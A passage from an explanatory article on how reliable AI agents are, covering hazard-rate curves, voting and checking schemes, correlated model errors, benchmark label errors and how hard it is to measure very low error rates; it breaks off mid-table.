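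Hamilton interpreted the results to mean that an agent becomes less likely to fail once it survives the early part of a task, and that people are better than models at correcting their own errors. Ord accepted the main point within two weeks and withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, because the shape parameter was significantly below 1 for every model. Compared with his earlier formula, a declining hazard rate implies more success on tasks beyond the 50 percent horizon and less on tasks well short of it.

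### Why the curves disagree about 99 percent

The Weibull curve and METR's own log-logistic curve fit the data about equally well. In Hamilton's comparison, each curve fitted seven of the models better than the other did. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that they also did about equally well at predicting results on tasks left out of the fitting. But Ord reports that the 99 percent horizon is one twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under the log-logistic.

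The log-logistic curve is easiest to write in odds:

odds of success = (T/t)^β

Here β controls how steeply success falls with length. Both curves pass through 50 percent at length T, and they have the same slope there when β is about 1.39 times κ. The table shows the resulting horizons for an agent with a 50 percent horizon of 100 minutes and a Weibull shape of 0.6.

| Required success rate | Constant hazard | Weibull | Log-logistic |
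|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 232 minutes | 407 minutes | 529 minutes |
| 50% | 100 minutes | 100 minutes | 100 minutes |
| 80% | 32 minutes | 15 minutes | 19 minutes |
| 99% | 87 seconds | 5 seconds | 24 seconds |
| 99.9% | 9 seconds | 0.1 seconds | 1.5 seconds |

The Weibull and log-logistic columns are close at 80 percent but far apart at 99.9 percent. On very short tasks, the failure rate is roughly proportional to task length raised to the power κ under the Weibull curve and β under the log-logistic. Because κ is smaller, shortening a task removes fewer failures under the Weibull curve. Near the top of the scale, adding one more nine requires tasks 46 times shorter under the Weibull curve, 16 times shorter under the log-logistic and 10 times shorter under a constant hazard.

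In this example the gap at 99 percent is about fivefold, not twentyfold, but it depends heavily on the curve's shape. Lowering κ from 0.6 to 0.5 widens the gap to nineteenfold but shortens the 80 percent horizon only from 15 minutes to 10. Results from the middle of the curve can therefore hardly distinguish the two values of κ. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve on general grounds but calls the 99 percent horizons "deeply uncertain", and METR does not report them.

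Failures on easy tasks can also distort the middle of the curve. Models occasionally fail tasks that should take a person only a few minutes, and these failures make the fitted log-logistic curve shallower. When METR recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results had improved. Its 80 percent horizon nearly doubled.

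### Mixed difficulty

Both curves have a more basic problem, which is that METR compares one-hour tasks with two-hour tasks instead of observing the same task at the one-hour and two-hour marks. Tasks of the same length can differ a great deal in how hard they are for a model.

Suppose half of all tasks are hard, so that the agent has a 50 percent chance of failing in each hour, and half are easy, with a 5 percent chance. Neither rate ever changes. For 1,000 tasks, the numbers develop like this:

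| Hour | Hard tasks not yet failed at its start | Easy tasks not yet failed at its start | Average hazard in that hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 27.5% |
| 2 | 250 | 475 | 20.5% |
| 3 | 125 | 451 | 14.8% |
| 10 | 1 | 315 | 5.1% |

The agent's hazard is constant on every task, but the average hazard falls because the agent fails most of the hard tasks early, which leaves mainly easy ones. Someone who saw only the last column might wrongly conclude that the agent gets more reliable as it works.

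Ord had warned of this in a footnote to the original essay, so it is odd that the retraction does not mention it. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, later showed that a mixture of tasks can produce any Weibull curve with a shape below 1, whether the hazard within each task is constant or rising. A fitted shape of 0.6 therefore cannot show that hazards fall within tasks. If all tasks share one shape and the mix of difficulty is the same at every length, it shows only that the shared shape is at least 0.6.

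The same problem weakens the comparison between people and models. Hamilton fitted a separate curve to each model, but the human curve pools many people of different ability. Ord had noted in 2025 that pooling people also makes the hazard appear to fall. The human shape parameter of 0.37 could mean that people recover better from errors, or only that they vary more in ability.

There is good evidence that difficulty is this mixed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes repeated runs of GPT-5, which had a 50 percent time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally launches six runs per task. If every run near the horizon were a coin flip, all six would agree on only about 3 percent of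 tasks, rather than the two thirds observed.

The pattern extends well beyond GPT-5. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. A system's repeated runs on a task all had the same result in 83 percent of cases, compared with the roughly 60 percent they would expect if only human time mattered. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimated that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for a model as an average task 4.7 times longer.

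A 50 percent time horizon of two hours therefore mostly means that an agent can reliably do some two-hour tasks and not others, rather than that it has an even chance on each. Knowing which tasks it can do reliably may be more useful to someone deciding what work to give it than knowing its average success rate.

### Can the hazard rise and fall at once?

The step-by-step tests and the task suites can both be right if tasks differ in difficulty. If every hazard in the same 1,000 tasks rises by a fifth in the second hour, from 50 to 60 percent on hard tasks and from 5 to 6 percent on easy ones, the average hazard still falls from 27.5 to 24.6 percent. Scoring each run step by step would show the rise within each group, while plotting success against task length would show the fall in the average.

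Repeated runs can test whether the hazard is constant within each task, even when results are averaged over easy and hard tasks. If a task has a constant hazard, succeeding at it twice is as likely as succeeding once at a task twice as long with the same hazard. In the first example, an agent succeeds on both of two attempts at a one-hour task 25 percent of the time if the task is hard and 90.25 percent if it is easy, or 57.6 percent on average. Its success rate on two-hour tasks is also 57.6 percent. If hazards fell during a task, the agent would be more likely to succeed once at the longer task than twice at the shorter one, and if they rose, it would be less likely.

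Zhao applied a version of this test to METR's published runs and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. In METR's older data, the results pointed to a rising hazard for the five models with horizons of at least 100 minutes, including GPT-5 and o3. The evidence of a rise was weaker in METR's newer data. When Zhao excluded tasks whose human times were expert estimates rather than measurements, none of the ten leading models showed a clear rise.

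The test depends on strong assumptions, including that the mix of hard and easy tasks is the same at every length and that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. The second assumption may be false. If tasks that take people twice as long are usually more than twice as hard for a model, the results would look the same even if no agent's hazard rose during its work. Zhao points this out and proposes running agents repeatedly on the same task cut off at several different lengths.

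The controlled tests cannot fill this gap by themselves. Self-conditioning was strongest in models that answered without thinking and disappeared in the thinking versions of Qwen3, and the leading agents of 2026 think before they act. Agents on METR's tasks can also run their code, notice failures and fix them, whereas the strictest score that Sinha and colleagues used ended a run at the first wrong sum. A constant hazard on each task, with difficulty varying between tasks, remains a reasonable working assumption for these agents, but it is far from established.

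Whether hazards are constant also affects what we can infer about errors from a longer time horizon. If every task has a constant hazard, halving all the hazards doubles the time horizon at every success rate, even when tasks differ in difficulty. The web edition of *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) extends this rule to hazards of any shape, but the rule fails when hazards rise or fall during a task. If they fall with a shape of 0.6, halving them makes every horizon about 3.2 times as long, and if they rise with a shape of 2, only about 1.4 times. METR's early estimates, in which the 50 percent horizon doubles every 212 days and the 80 percent horizon every 213, are consistent with all three cases, because in each of them all the horizons grow by the same factor.

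## How far can checking, retrying and voting lower the error rate?

An agent can be more reliable than the language model inside it because developers can add software that tests the model's work, retries failed steps, or runs the same question several times and takes the most common answer. How much this helps depends mainly on which errors get past the software.

### Catching errors and redoing the step

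Suppose a model gets a share e of its steps wrong, a check catches a share d of those errors, and the model redoes every step that fails the check. Most of the errors that remain are the ones the check missed:

remaining error rate ≈ (1 − d) × e

A check that catches 90 percent of errors cuts a 1 percent error rate to about 0.1 percent, which adds one nine. A check that catches 99 percent adds two nines.

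The formula assumes that the second attempt succeeds. If a model makes 10 errors in 1,000 steps and the check catches 9, one error remains. Redoing the 9 steps adds only 0.09 errors if the model fails on 1 percent of them. But steps that the model got wrong once are probably harder than average. If it gets half of them wrong again and nothing checks the second attempt, it adds 4.5 errors, and the error rate falls only to 0.55 percent. Checking every new attempt and redoing the step until it passes would lower the rate to about 0.18 percent.

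The formula also ignores false alarms. If the check rejects 5 percent of correct steps, the model has to redo about 58 of every 1,000 steps to fix 9 errors. This mostly wastes time, but each redone step can also fail. Even if only 1 percent of them do, about 1.6 errors per 1,000 steps remain, compared with 1.1 without false alarms.

Finally, the system must be able to undo a failed step. Developers can test code before anybody uses it. But the agent in Wang and colleagues' simulated company messaged the wrong person, and a second attempt would not have unsent the message.

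Programming suits this method because developers can write unit tests, short programs that run a piece of code and compare the result with the expected one. In *Evaluating Long-Horizon Reasoning and Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Schweim and Ahmad (2026) had ten models repeatedly extend and rework a growing Python program. After each failed test, the model had one chance to fix its code. GPT-5 got furthest and recovered from errors most often, but some smaller models recovered well without getting especially far. The same check can therefore help two models of similar accuracy by quite different amounts.

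A model can also check its own work, but the check is as fallible as the model. Sinha and colleagues tested this on their running-total task by telling models to verify the last total on every turn and recalculate it if necessary. Gemma3 models that wrote out their reasoning did better at first. However, the rechecking used up their context window, the amount of text a model can process at once, and their accuracy later collapsed more sharply. The thinking versions of Qwen3 hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the recheck.

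### Taking a majority vote

Without a reliable test, developers can still sample several answers and take a vote. The majority of three independent attempts is wrong if at least two of them are wrong. Exactly two fail with probability 3e²(1 − e) and all three with probability e³, which adds up to

error rate of the majority = 3e² − 2e³

A majority vote over three independent answers turns an error rate of 10 percent into 2.8 percent, and 1 percent into 0.03 percent. These figures treat any two wrong answers as a wrong majority, so the vote may do better if wrong answers can differ from each other. When errors are rare, the vote roughly doubles the number of nines and then subtracts half a nine, so it helps accurate models most and doesn't help a model that is wrong half the time.

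The attempts may not be independent, though. A misleading question can produce the same wrong answer every time. Suppose that a tenth of a model's errors occur in all attempts at once, while the rest are independent:

| Error rate of one attempt | Majority of three, independent errors | Majority of three, a tenth of errors shared | Unlimited votes, a tenth of errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 3.3% | 1% |
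| 1% | 0.03% | 0.12% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 0.0003% | 0.0102% | 0.01% |

The shared errors hardly affect a vote of three when the error rate is 10 percent, but at 0.1 percent they make the majority wrong 34 times as often as independent errors would. More votes can't remove them, so voting can add at most one nine in this example, the same limit as for a check that misses a tenth of errors.

The idea of voting among unreliable parts comes from the early years of computing. The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, asked how to build a dependable machine from parts that sometimes malfunction. (The lectures appeared in print in 1956.) In a long chain of such parts, errors accumulate until the output is no better than a coin flip. He proposed feeding the same input to three copies of a machine and passing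 their outputs through a part that reports the majority. That part can malfunction too. If it does so with probability ε, and each copy is wrong with probability e, the final output is wrong with probability

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3e² − 2e³)

The result of a vote can never be more reliable than the part that counts the votes. If each part fails less than one sixth of the time, repeated voting can hold the error rate steady, at about 10 percent for parts that fail 8 percent of the time. If parts fail more than one sixth of the time, the error rate drifts towards 50 percent even with voting.

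Von Neumann called a full design on this principle "impractical" because each extra layer of the machine roughly tripled the number of parts, so ten layers would take about 59,000 parts. He then described a scheme that carries each signal on a large bundle of wires and can make the final error rate as low as the designer wants. The scheme relies on errors in different wires staying independent, so it shuffles the wires between stages.

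Systems built on language models largely avoid the problem of an unreliable vote counter, because ordinary code counts the votes and practically never miscounts. Voting still depends on the errors being independent.

### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting to get a language model through more than a million dependent steps without a mistake. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another with the help of a third. Only one disk may be moved at a time, and a larger disk may never sit on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. In earlier tests, leading models working alone had usually failed beyond five or six disks.

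The researchers gave each move to a separate call to gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. The prompt contained the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and the model had to return the next move and the new position. No call included the transcript of earlier ones, which prevented the effect Sinha and colleagues had observed, where old errors lead to new ones. Even so, at roughly one error per thousand moves, a model would make about a thousand mistakes over the whole task.

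To remove them, the system sampled answers for each move until one was three votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability p, and all wrong votes go to the same rival answer, a required lead of k votes selects the right move with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If errors are independent and the error rate e is small, requiring a lead of k votes reduces the chance of choosing the wrong move to about e^k. A lead of three therefore turns three nines into nine. At one error per thousand votes, a lead of two would leave about one mistake in the million moves, and a lead of three about one mistake in a thousand complete runs.

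This took at least three calls per move, or more than three million in total. The necessary lead grows slowly with the length of the task. At the same error rate, a task a thousand times longer would need a lead of four instead of three. Cognizant (2025), the company whose AI lab ran the experiment, reports that small models gave the most reliability per dollar. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that more expensive reasoning models would have cost more even with no errors and only one call per move.

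The main uncertainty was whether errors were independent. In a preliminary test, the researchers ran the model twice on the same 10,000 moves and found no move that it got wrong both times. This is weak evidence of independence, because at one error per thousand moves, each run would contain about ten errors, and even if a tenth of them were shared, there would be a one-in-three chance of seeing no overlap. The full run is much stronger evidence, because if a tenth of errors had been shared, the vote would have chosen the wrong move about a hundred times.

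Some errors clustered on particular moves. One move took 18 votes to settle, for no obvious reason. The researchers also found more moves with two wrong first votes than independence would predict. They reduced the number of such moves by discarding answers that were badly formatted or too long, because the model's reasoning had often gone wrong in those answers. A single move on which the model gave a wrong answer more often than the right one could still have made the run fail, because extra votes would have made that wrong answer more likely to win.

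The method also depends on very small steps. At one error per thousand moves, a call that had to make 10,000 moves in a row would get them all right about once in 22,000 attempts, so a vote would almost never include two correct answers. In this puzzle, each answer is short enough to compare exactly, and the next call needs no record of earlier moves beyond the current position. The researchers also supplied the strategy, and they acknowledge that a simple program could have solved the puzzle. In a smaller experiment, they had models break multiplication problems into parts themselves. With voting, the system solved every problem with five-digit numbers and about 95 percent of those with six-digit numbers.

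Sinha and colleagues got much less from voting, although their task also consisted of tiny steps. They sampled several answers per turn from Gemma3 12B, using about as many tokens as one answer with written reasoning. The majority vote was only marginally more accurate than a single answer without reasoning, and much less accurate than an answer with it. One likely cause is that every sample continued the same transcript, including any mistakes in it. The samples also had no written reasoning, whereas gpt-4.1-mini reasoned in writing about each Hanoi move before answering.

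### Errors that models share

Repeated attempts can be almost useless on harder questions. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) had 28 models approve or reject factual claims, maths solutions, programs and answers to trick questions. They estimated the correlation between voters' errors, where 0 means the errors are independent and 1 means the voters err on the same cases. The median was 1.00 for repeated samples from one model, and a vote among three samples brought almost no benefit.

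The contrast with the Hanoi experiment probably arises because gpt-4.1-mini could make each move correctly and only occasionally slipped, while a model that has learned a common misconception will usually repeat it. Sampling randomness does not explain the contrast, since Li and Hai used a more random setting than Meyerson and colleagues did. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in numerical estimates. Repeated answers to each question scattered independently around their average, but the averages tended to be wrong, and different models erred in the same direction. Averaging more answers reduces the scatter but not the shared error.

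Combining answers from different models helps more than resampling one model, but less than you might expect from models built by different companies, because their errors overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier work.

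Newer models' errors are also correlated, which limits what voting can gain. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses. On one test, the models averaged 92 percent accuracy and their majority vote reached 93.3 percent. If their errors had been independent, the vote would have reached about 98 percent. On a second test, on safety, the vote scored 68 percent, below the models' average of 71 percent.

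Voting can also do worse than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voting together got 84.3 percent of questions right, while the best model alone got 90.5 percent. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4 percent of the questions, but the majority often outvoted it. When models got the same question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

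Choosing the right model for each question would avoid this, but it fails when every model is wrong. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that 67 models all failed on 17 of 330 competition maths problems, or 5.2 percent, so no method that selects one of their answers could exceed 94.8 percent accuracy. A statistical model fitted to the overlap between pairs of models predicted that all would fail on only about 2 percent, so measuring pairs can make a large group look safer than it is. Seventeen problems is a small sample, and the official answers to some of them may be wrong. In a separate test on a smaller pool, software that learned to pick a model for each question gained almost nothing over always using the best one.

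### Where extra nines are cheap

A good test can make a mediocre model very reliable. Suppose a model succeeds on half its attempts, and a test catches 99.9 percent of its failures without rejecting any correct work. If the model retries until an attempt passes, it needs about two attempts on average, and about one accepted result in a thousand is wrong. Programming with thorough tests can come close to this, as long as failed attempts do no damage.

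Retrying works only if the model can eventually succeed. In METR's repeated runs, GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of tasks near its time horizon. On those tasks, a perfect test would catch every failure, but retrying would still not produce a success. If the system declined those tasks instead of submitting bad work, its error rate could fall to zero while its accuracy stayed at about two thirds.

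Systems that can decline may also require more than a simple majority to approve a proposal. This lets through fewer bad proposals but rejects more good ones, so the best threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. In Li and Hai's tests, choosing the threshold on that basis reduced the average loss by about 13 percent compared with simple majority voting. Accounting for shared errors reduced it by about another 3 percent.

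Voting without a test works best on small steps that have one short, correct answer and where the model's errors are occasional slips. It helps much less with legal questions, forecasts and judgments of quality, where models often make the same mistake and their agreement can be misleading. Adding nines of reliability on those tasks requires better models or new information, such as a source to check the answer against.

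For an irreversible action, such as sending a confidential file to a stranger, the check has to happen before the agent acts. The agent can prepare the message and have separate software compare the recipient with an approved list. That check can catch a wrong address, but not a mistake that only the recipient's reaction would reveal.

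## Can very low error rates be measured?

Claims of three or more nines are hard to verify. As failures become rarer, researchers need more attempts to see any. Mistakes in the benchmark also start to outnumber mistakes by the model, so a score can stop rising while the model keeps improving.

### How many attempts does it take?

A system that completes 100 attempts without a failure may still fail once in a thousand. If its error rate is e and the attempts are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − e)ⁿ. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the error rate at which that chance drops to 5 percent:

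(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05, and therefore e ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Showing three nines takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure, and showing five nines takes about 300,000.

A system with exactly three nines would probably fail this test, because it would get through 3,000 attempts without a failure only 5 percent of the time. A system would need about 3.6 nines to have an even chance of passing. If testers allow one failure, they need about 4,700 attempts to show three nines.

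Few tests of AI agents are close to that size. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. The airline part of τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, also has 50 tasks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general-purpose assistants, and Nguyen and Fithian analysed 228 tasks from METR.

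| Test | Tasks | Highest error rate consistent with a perfect score | Nines shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| TheoPhysEval, or τ-bench airline | 50 | 6% | 1.2 |
| GAIA | 165 | 1.8% | 1.7 |
| METR's tasks | 228 | 1.3% | 1.9 |
| An imaginary larger test | 3,000 | 0.1% | 3.0 |

Even a perfect score on any of the real tests would not show that an agent had reached two nines. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 physics problems, or 98 percent, but that result is also consistent with an accuracy of about 91 percent. Chandra and colleagues ran each agent through the full set only once per condition, and they ask readers to keep this uncertainty in mind.

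Comparing two systems takes even more questions. If each system answers its own random set, a difference between error rates of 20 and 10 percent typically reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance at about 100 questions each. For 2 and 1 percent it takes about 1,100, and for 0.2 and 0.1 percent about 11,500. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 text benchmarks, which ranged from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand. They rated 29 as highly saturated because the top five models' scores were so close together. Larger benchmarks tended to be less saturated, partly because the researchers assumed less noise in larger ones when calculating the ratings.

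Rerunning the same tasks adds less information than running new ones. Five runs of GAIA's 165 tasks make 825 attempts, but if each task always had the same result, the 660 repeat attempts would add nothing about how a system does on new tasks. METR's tasks are fairly close to this case, since a system's repeated runs on a task usually all succeed or all fail.

Low error rates are much easier to measure when a program can generate the tasks and mark the answers. Meyerson and colleagues built a voting system that made 1,048,575 Towers of Hanoi moves without a mistake. If the moves count as independent attempts, its error rate was below about 3 in a million, which means its reliability was above about 5.5 nines. But that result applies only to moves in one puzzle.

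### What a wrong answer key does to the score

For most other tasks, people write the official answers, and they make mistakes. A label error is a question whose official answer or grading rule is wrong. If label errors make up a share b of the questions, and the grader rejects correct answers to all of them, then

measured error rate = b + (1 − b)e

This ignores the rare cases in which the model makes the same mistake as the answer key. With 3 percent of the official answers wrong, a model's progress looks like this:

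| True error rate | Measured error rate | True nines | Measured nines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.7% | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| 1% | 4.0% | 2.0 | 1.40 |
| 0.1% | 3.1% | 3.0 | 1.51 |
| 0 | 3.0% | no limit | 1.52 |

When the true error rate falls by 90 percent, from 1 to 0.1 percent, the measured rate falls by only about 22 percent, from 4.0 to 3.1 percent. A model that always answered correctly would score 97 percent, so a higher score would be a reason to suspect that the model had memorised the official answers, including the wrong ones.

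### How common are these mistakes?

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned up questions from fifteen older benchmarks. They gave each question to several leading models and checked by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answers in the answer keys and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. One contradictory maths problem begins with ten stalls of cows and later mentions twenty.

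Reviewers checked 300 questions from GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, removed 26 and corrected the answer to one. They therefore changed or removed 9 percent of the questions, although the introduction to their paper gives 5 percent. Leading models were already scoring around 95 percent on GSM8K, so models do not always lose a point on a faulty question. They can often infer the intended meaning.

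Cleaning GSM8K cut the average number of errors per model from 10.1 to 5.2. On eight of the fourteen benchmarks where this comparison was possible, faulty questions had caused at least three quarters of the errors. But they had caused only 5 percent of the errors in high-school maths and 10 percent in a test of what pronouns refer to, so faulty questions don't always account for the last few points that models miss on an old benchmark.

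The models' remaining errors were genuine mistakes, and some followed a pattern. An early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet calculated that a school trip needed exactly 737 buses, then rounded up to 738. On similar problems whose answer was a prime number, it made this mistake 20 percent of the time. When asked which of two events happened second, three other models named the first more than 85 percent of the time. All of these models date from January 2025 or earlier, so their error rates are weak evidence about current models.

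The cleaned benchmarks also have limits. Vendrow and colleagues treat a perfect score as the sign of a reliable model, but their largest cleaned set has 274 questions, so a perfect score on it shows only that the error rate is below about 1.1 percent. They also could not catch faulty questions on which every model gave the official answer. Relabelling introduces errors too. Of 100 questions that another team's experts had already reviewed, Vendrow and colleagues disagreed with that team about one, and concluded that an expert had replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

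Agent benchmarks can contain far more faults, because their designers have to specify what an agent should do as well as what it should answer. In τ-bench, an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes records in a database according to a company's policy. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found faults in the official solutions to 24 of the 50 airline tasks. One solution gave a passenger $150 for a delayed flight, although the policy allowed compensation only if the passenger changed or cancelled the booking. Other tasks accepted just one order of steps when several were valid. Thirty-one of the 50 instructions also lacked necessary details, such as which of a customer's two credit cards to use.

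Cuadron and colleagues estimate that these problems capped airline scores at around 70 percent. After they corrected the tasks and clarified the instructions, GPT-5 went from scoring lowest of three models to scoring highest.

Faulty grading can also raise scores. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38 percent of the airline tasks. The grader mainly checks the final state of the database, and in some tasks the right response is to refuse the customer's request and leave the database unchanged. The benchmark rejects some correct work and accepts some failures, so adding a constant can't correct its scores.

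Expert-written answers can also be wrong. Chandra and colleagues initially marked several more of GPT-6 Astra's physics answers wrong. They then consulted the experts who had contributed the problems, who found subtle errors in their own solutions. In every such case, Astra's answer was right. Without this recheck, most of the errors counted against the model would have been the experts' own.

Rechecking only the answers that disagree with the key can overstate a model's accuracy, because it misses wrong answers that match a wrong key. Such matches were unlikely in TheoPhysEval, where most answers were numbers that a model could not easily guess, but they are more likely with multiple-choice questions.

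### Why METR does not report a 99 percent time horizon

METR publishes time horizons at 50 and 80 percent success, but not at 99 percent. It explains that a 99 percent horizon would require many more tasks, and that these would have to be very short. Very short tasks are harder to design, and it is harder to time people on them reliably. Broken tasks and choices of method, such as which curve to fit, would also affect the result much more than they do at the lower success rates.

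In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) estimates that about 300 highly diverse tasks are needed in each range of lengths, which matches the 3/n rule for an error rate of 1 percent. METR's 2025 data contained only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, according to *how to game the metr plot*, though the suite has grown since. Even the 50 percent horizon becomes uncertain when there are too few tasks of the right length. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon.

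The share of label errors would also have to be far below 1 percent. If label errors kept every model at 98 percent on even the shortest tasks, every model would have a measured 99 percent horizon of zero.

METR nevertheless expects the true 99 percent horizon to follow a similar trend to the 50 and 80 percent horizons, because those two have grown at very similar rates. This is plausible, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because METR calculates both from the same fitted curve, which has only two adjustable numbers. METR acknowledges that the two horizons are not fully independent. Better results on very long tasks can even lower the estimated 80 percent horizon.

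Some evidence suggests that the trend is easier to measure than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human task times could change horizons by a factor of 2.3, while doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. But that check was about how long tasks take people, and it did not test the rare failures and broken tasks that would matter most at 99 percent reliability.

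### Reading a score near the ceiling

A model whose score levels off at 96 percent may be losing points to errors in the answer key, failing the same hard questions every time, or making random mistakes on questions it usually gets right. Researchers can distinguish these causes by running the model repeatedly and rechecking the answer key.

Suppose researchers run a model ten times on the same 1,000 questions, and it fails an average of 40 per run. It fails 25 of the questions in every run. The other 15 failures in an average run come from a group of 60 questions, each of which it fails about a quarter of the time. Experts then check the answer key and find that it is wrong for 18 of the 25 questions the model always fails, and right for all the others.

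| Cause | Failures per run | What would remove them |
|---|---|---|
| Label errors | 18 | Correcting the answer key |
| Hard questions | 7 | A better model or new information |
| Random slips | 15 | Better consistency, or voting over several runs |

Removing the 18 faulty questions leaves 22 failures on 982 questions, an error rate of 2.2 percent instead of 4. A majority vote over many runs would remove nearly all the slips and lower the rate to about 0.7 percent.

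*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends suspecting a fault in the task or grader before blaming the model when a model fails a task in every one of many trials. The number of trials matters because a model that answers a question correctly one time in five will still fail all of five trials about a third of the time.

Some cases remain a matter of judgment. GPT-6 Astra failed only one physics problem, which no other model solved either. It asked for an equation that would produce a given curve. Chandra and colleagues admit that the solution plays on the terms in the question, but they kept the problem because researchers also have to work from slightly imprecise data. With web search, Claude Opus 5.5 failed that problem and three others, but it solved two of the four without search. In one of those two, it had taken its starting data from a published paper instead of from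 the question. Those two failures look more like slips than a lack of ability, although the change in conditions makes this uncertain.

Researchers also need to check a random sample of the answers that the grader accepted, since some may be wrong. The 3/n rule applies here too. If they check 300 accepted answers and find no mistakes, up to about 1 percent of all accepted answers could still be wrong.

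## Has the reliability of AI agents risen as fast as their accuracy?

Accuracy is an average over attempts, so it does not show whether an agent that solves a task once would solve it again. To measure this, researchers run each task several times and report either pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, or pass^k, the chance that all k succeed.

Suppose an agent solves a task 90 percent of the time and its attempts are independent. Its pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or 43 percent. Its pass@8 is almost 100 percent, since all eight attempts would fail only once in 100 million tries. Pass@8 matters to a programmer who can test eight attempts and keep one that works, but an airline whose agent gets the same request from eight passengers needs all eight handled correctly, which is what pass^8 measures.

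Two agents with equal accuracy can differ greatly on both:

| Agent | Accuracy | pass^8 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: always solves nine tasks in ten, always fails the tenth | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| B: has a 90 percent chance on every task | 90% | 43% | over 99.99% |

Agent A's owner can find out which tasks it fails and give them to someone else. Agent B might fail at any task, but voting over several runs would remove most of its errors. Real agents, such as GPT-5 in METR's repeated runs, fall between these two.

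### Two years of models on two benchmarks

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by a group at Princeton University, argues that reliability has improved much less than accuracy. The paper first appeared in February 2026, and a later version, revised for the machine-learning conference ICML, covers 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. The researchers tested them on GAIA's 165 tasks and on the 26 airline tasks left in τ-bench after they excluded faulty ones. The paper describes five runs per task. Where a model allowed it, the researchers set the randomness of its answers to zero, so any remaining variation came from other causes, such as rounding differences on busy servers.

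Their twelve measures fall into four groups:

- Consistency: do repeated runs have the same outcome, take similar actions and cost a similar amount?
- Robustness: how much accuracy does the agent keep when tools fail, data formats change or somebody rewords the instructions?
- Predictability: does the agent's stated confidence match its results?
- Safety: how often does the agent break a rule, and how serious are the violations?

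The overall reliability score is the average of the first three groups. The researchers report safety separately, because an average could hide a rare disaster.

The measure closest to pass^k is outcome consistency. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs on a task, its score for that task is

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

An agent scores 1 if it succeeds in all five runs or fails all five. Four successes out of five give 0.36, and three give 0.04. The February version of the paper mistakenly set the score to zero for every task with mixed results. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's online dashboard, explains that the old formula overestimated the variation between runs. The range of 30 to 75 percent in AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper*, the researchers' post about that version, is therefore out of date.

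On the corrected dashboard, the 15 agents' average accuracy on the two benchmarks ranges from 16.7 to 80.0 percent, but their overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. The researchers suggest that consistency is easier on τ-bench because agents have a limited set of actions, whereas on GAIA they work on the open web.

Two OpenAI models released four months apart show how uneven the changes can be. The τ-bench results below come from two pages of Princeton's dashboard, *GPT-5.2* and *GPT-5.5*.

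| Measure | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
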